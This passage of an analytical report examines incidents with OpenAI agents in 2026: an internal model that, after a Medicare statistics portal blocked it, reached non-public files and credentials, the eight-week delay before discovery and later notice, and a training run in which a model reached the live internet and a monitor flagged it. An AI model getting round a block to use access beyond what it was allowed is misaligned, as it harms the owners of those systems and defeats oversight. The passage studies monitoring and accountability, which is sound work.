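Their report is also weak evidence about the missed warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The one earlier transcript that the researchers describe, from 26 June, already showed an agent discovering a message board. The evidence about what staff saw and decided in May, June and early July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's account.

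### The Medicare portal

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident uncovered an earlier one. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it happened on 18 June, while an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. After the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to certain information, the model gained access to non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

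OpenAI found this case by reviewing old logs, not through a live alert. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in Australia's parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The evidence had been in the logs for nearly eight weeks before anyone found it. Australia's own systems had not detected the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that its government began investigating why.

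OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. On 10 September, it emailed an address that receives security tips from the public, and staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

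OpenAI also changed its account of the access. In the email of 10 September, it said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By 29 September, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), it was saying that the model had accessed credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. The first interpretation was incomplete even though the log was available.

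A rapid government review later made 18 recommendations. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that they include mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines. The government accepted all of them and plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. A reporting deadline could shorten the four weeks between discovery and notice, but not the eight weeks that passed before discovery.

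### The September training run

Monitoring was much faster on 20 September, when a model reached the live internet during a training run. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run.

The restrictions on internet access had failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening them, but by then OpenAI required reasoning monitors on training runs of this kind. The improvement over the Medicare case, from eight weeks to 15 minutes, is encouraging, but each figure comes from a single case, and the two do not show what share of such incidents OpenAI now detects. If the monitor missed an incident in another run that month, OpenAI might learn of it only from a later review of its logs, as it did with the Medicare portal.
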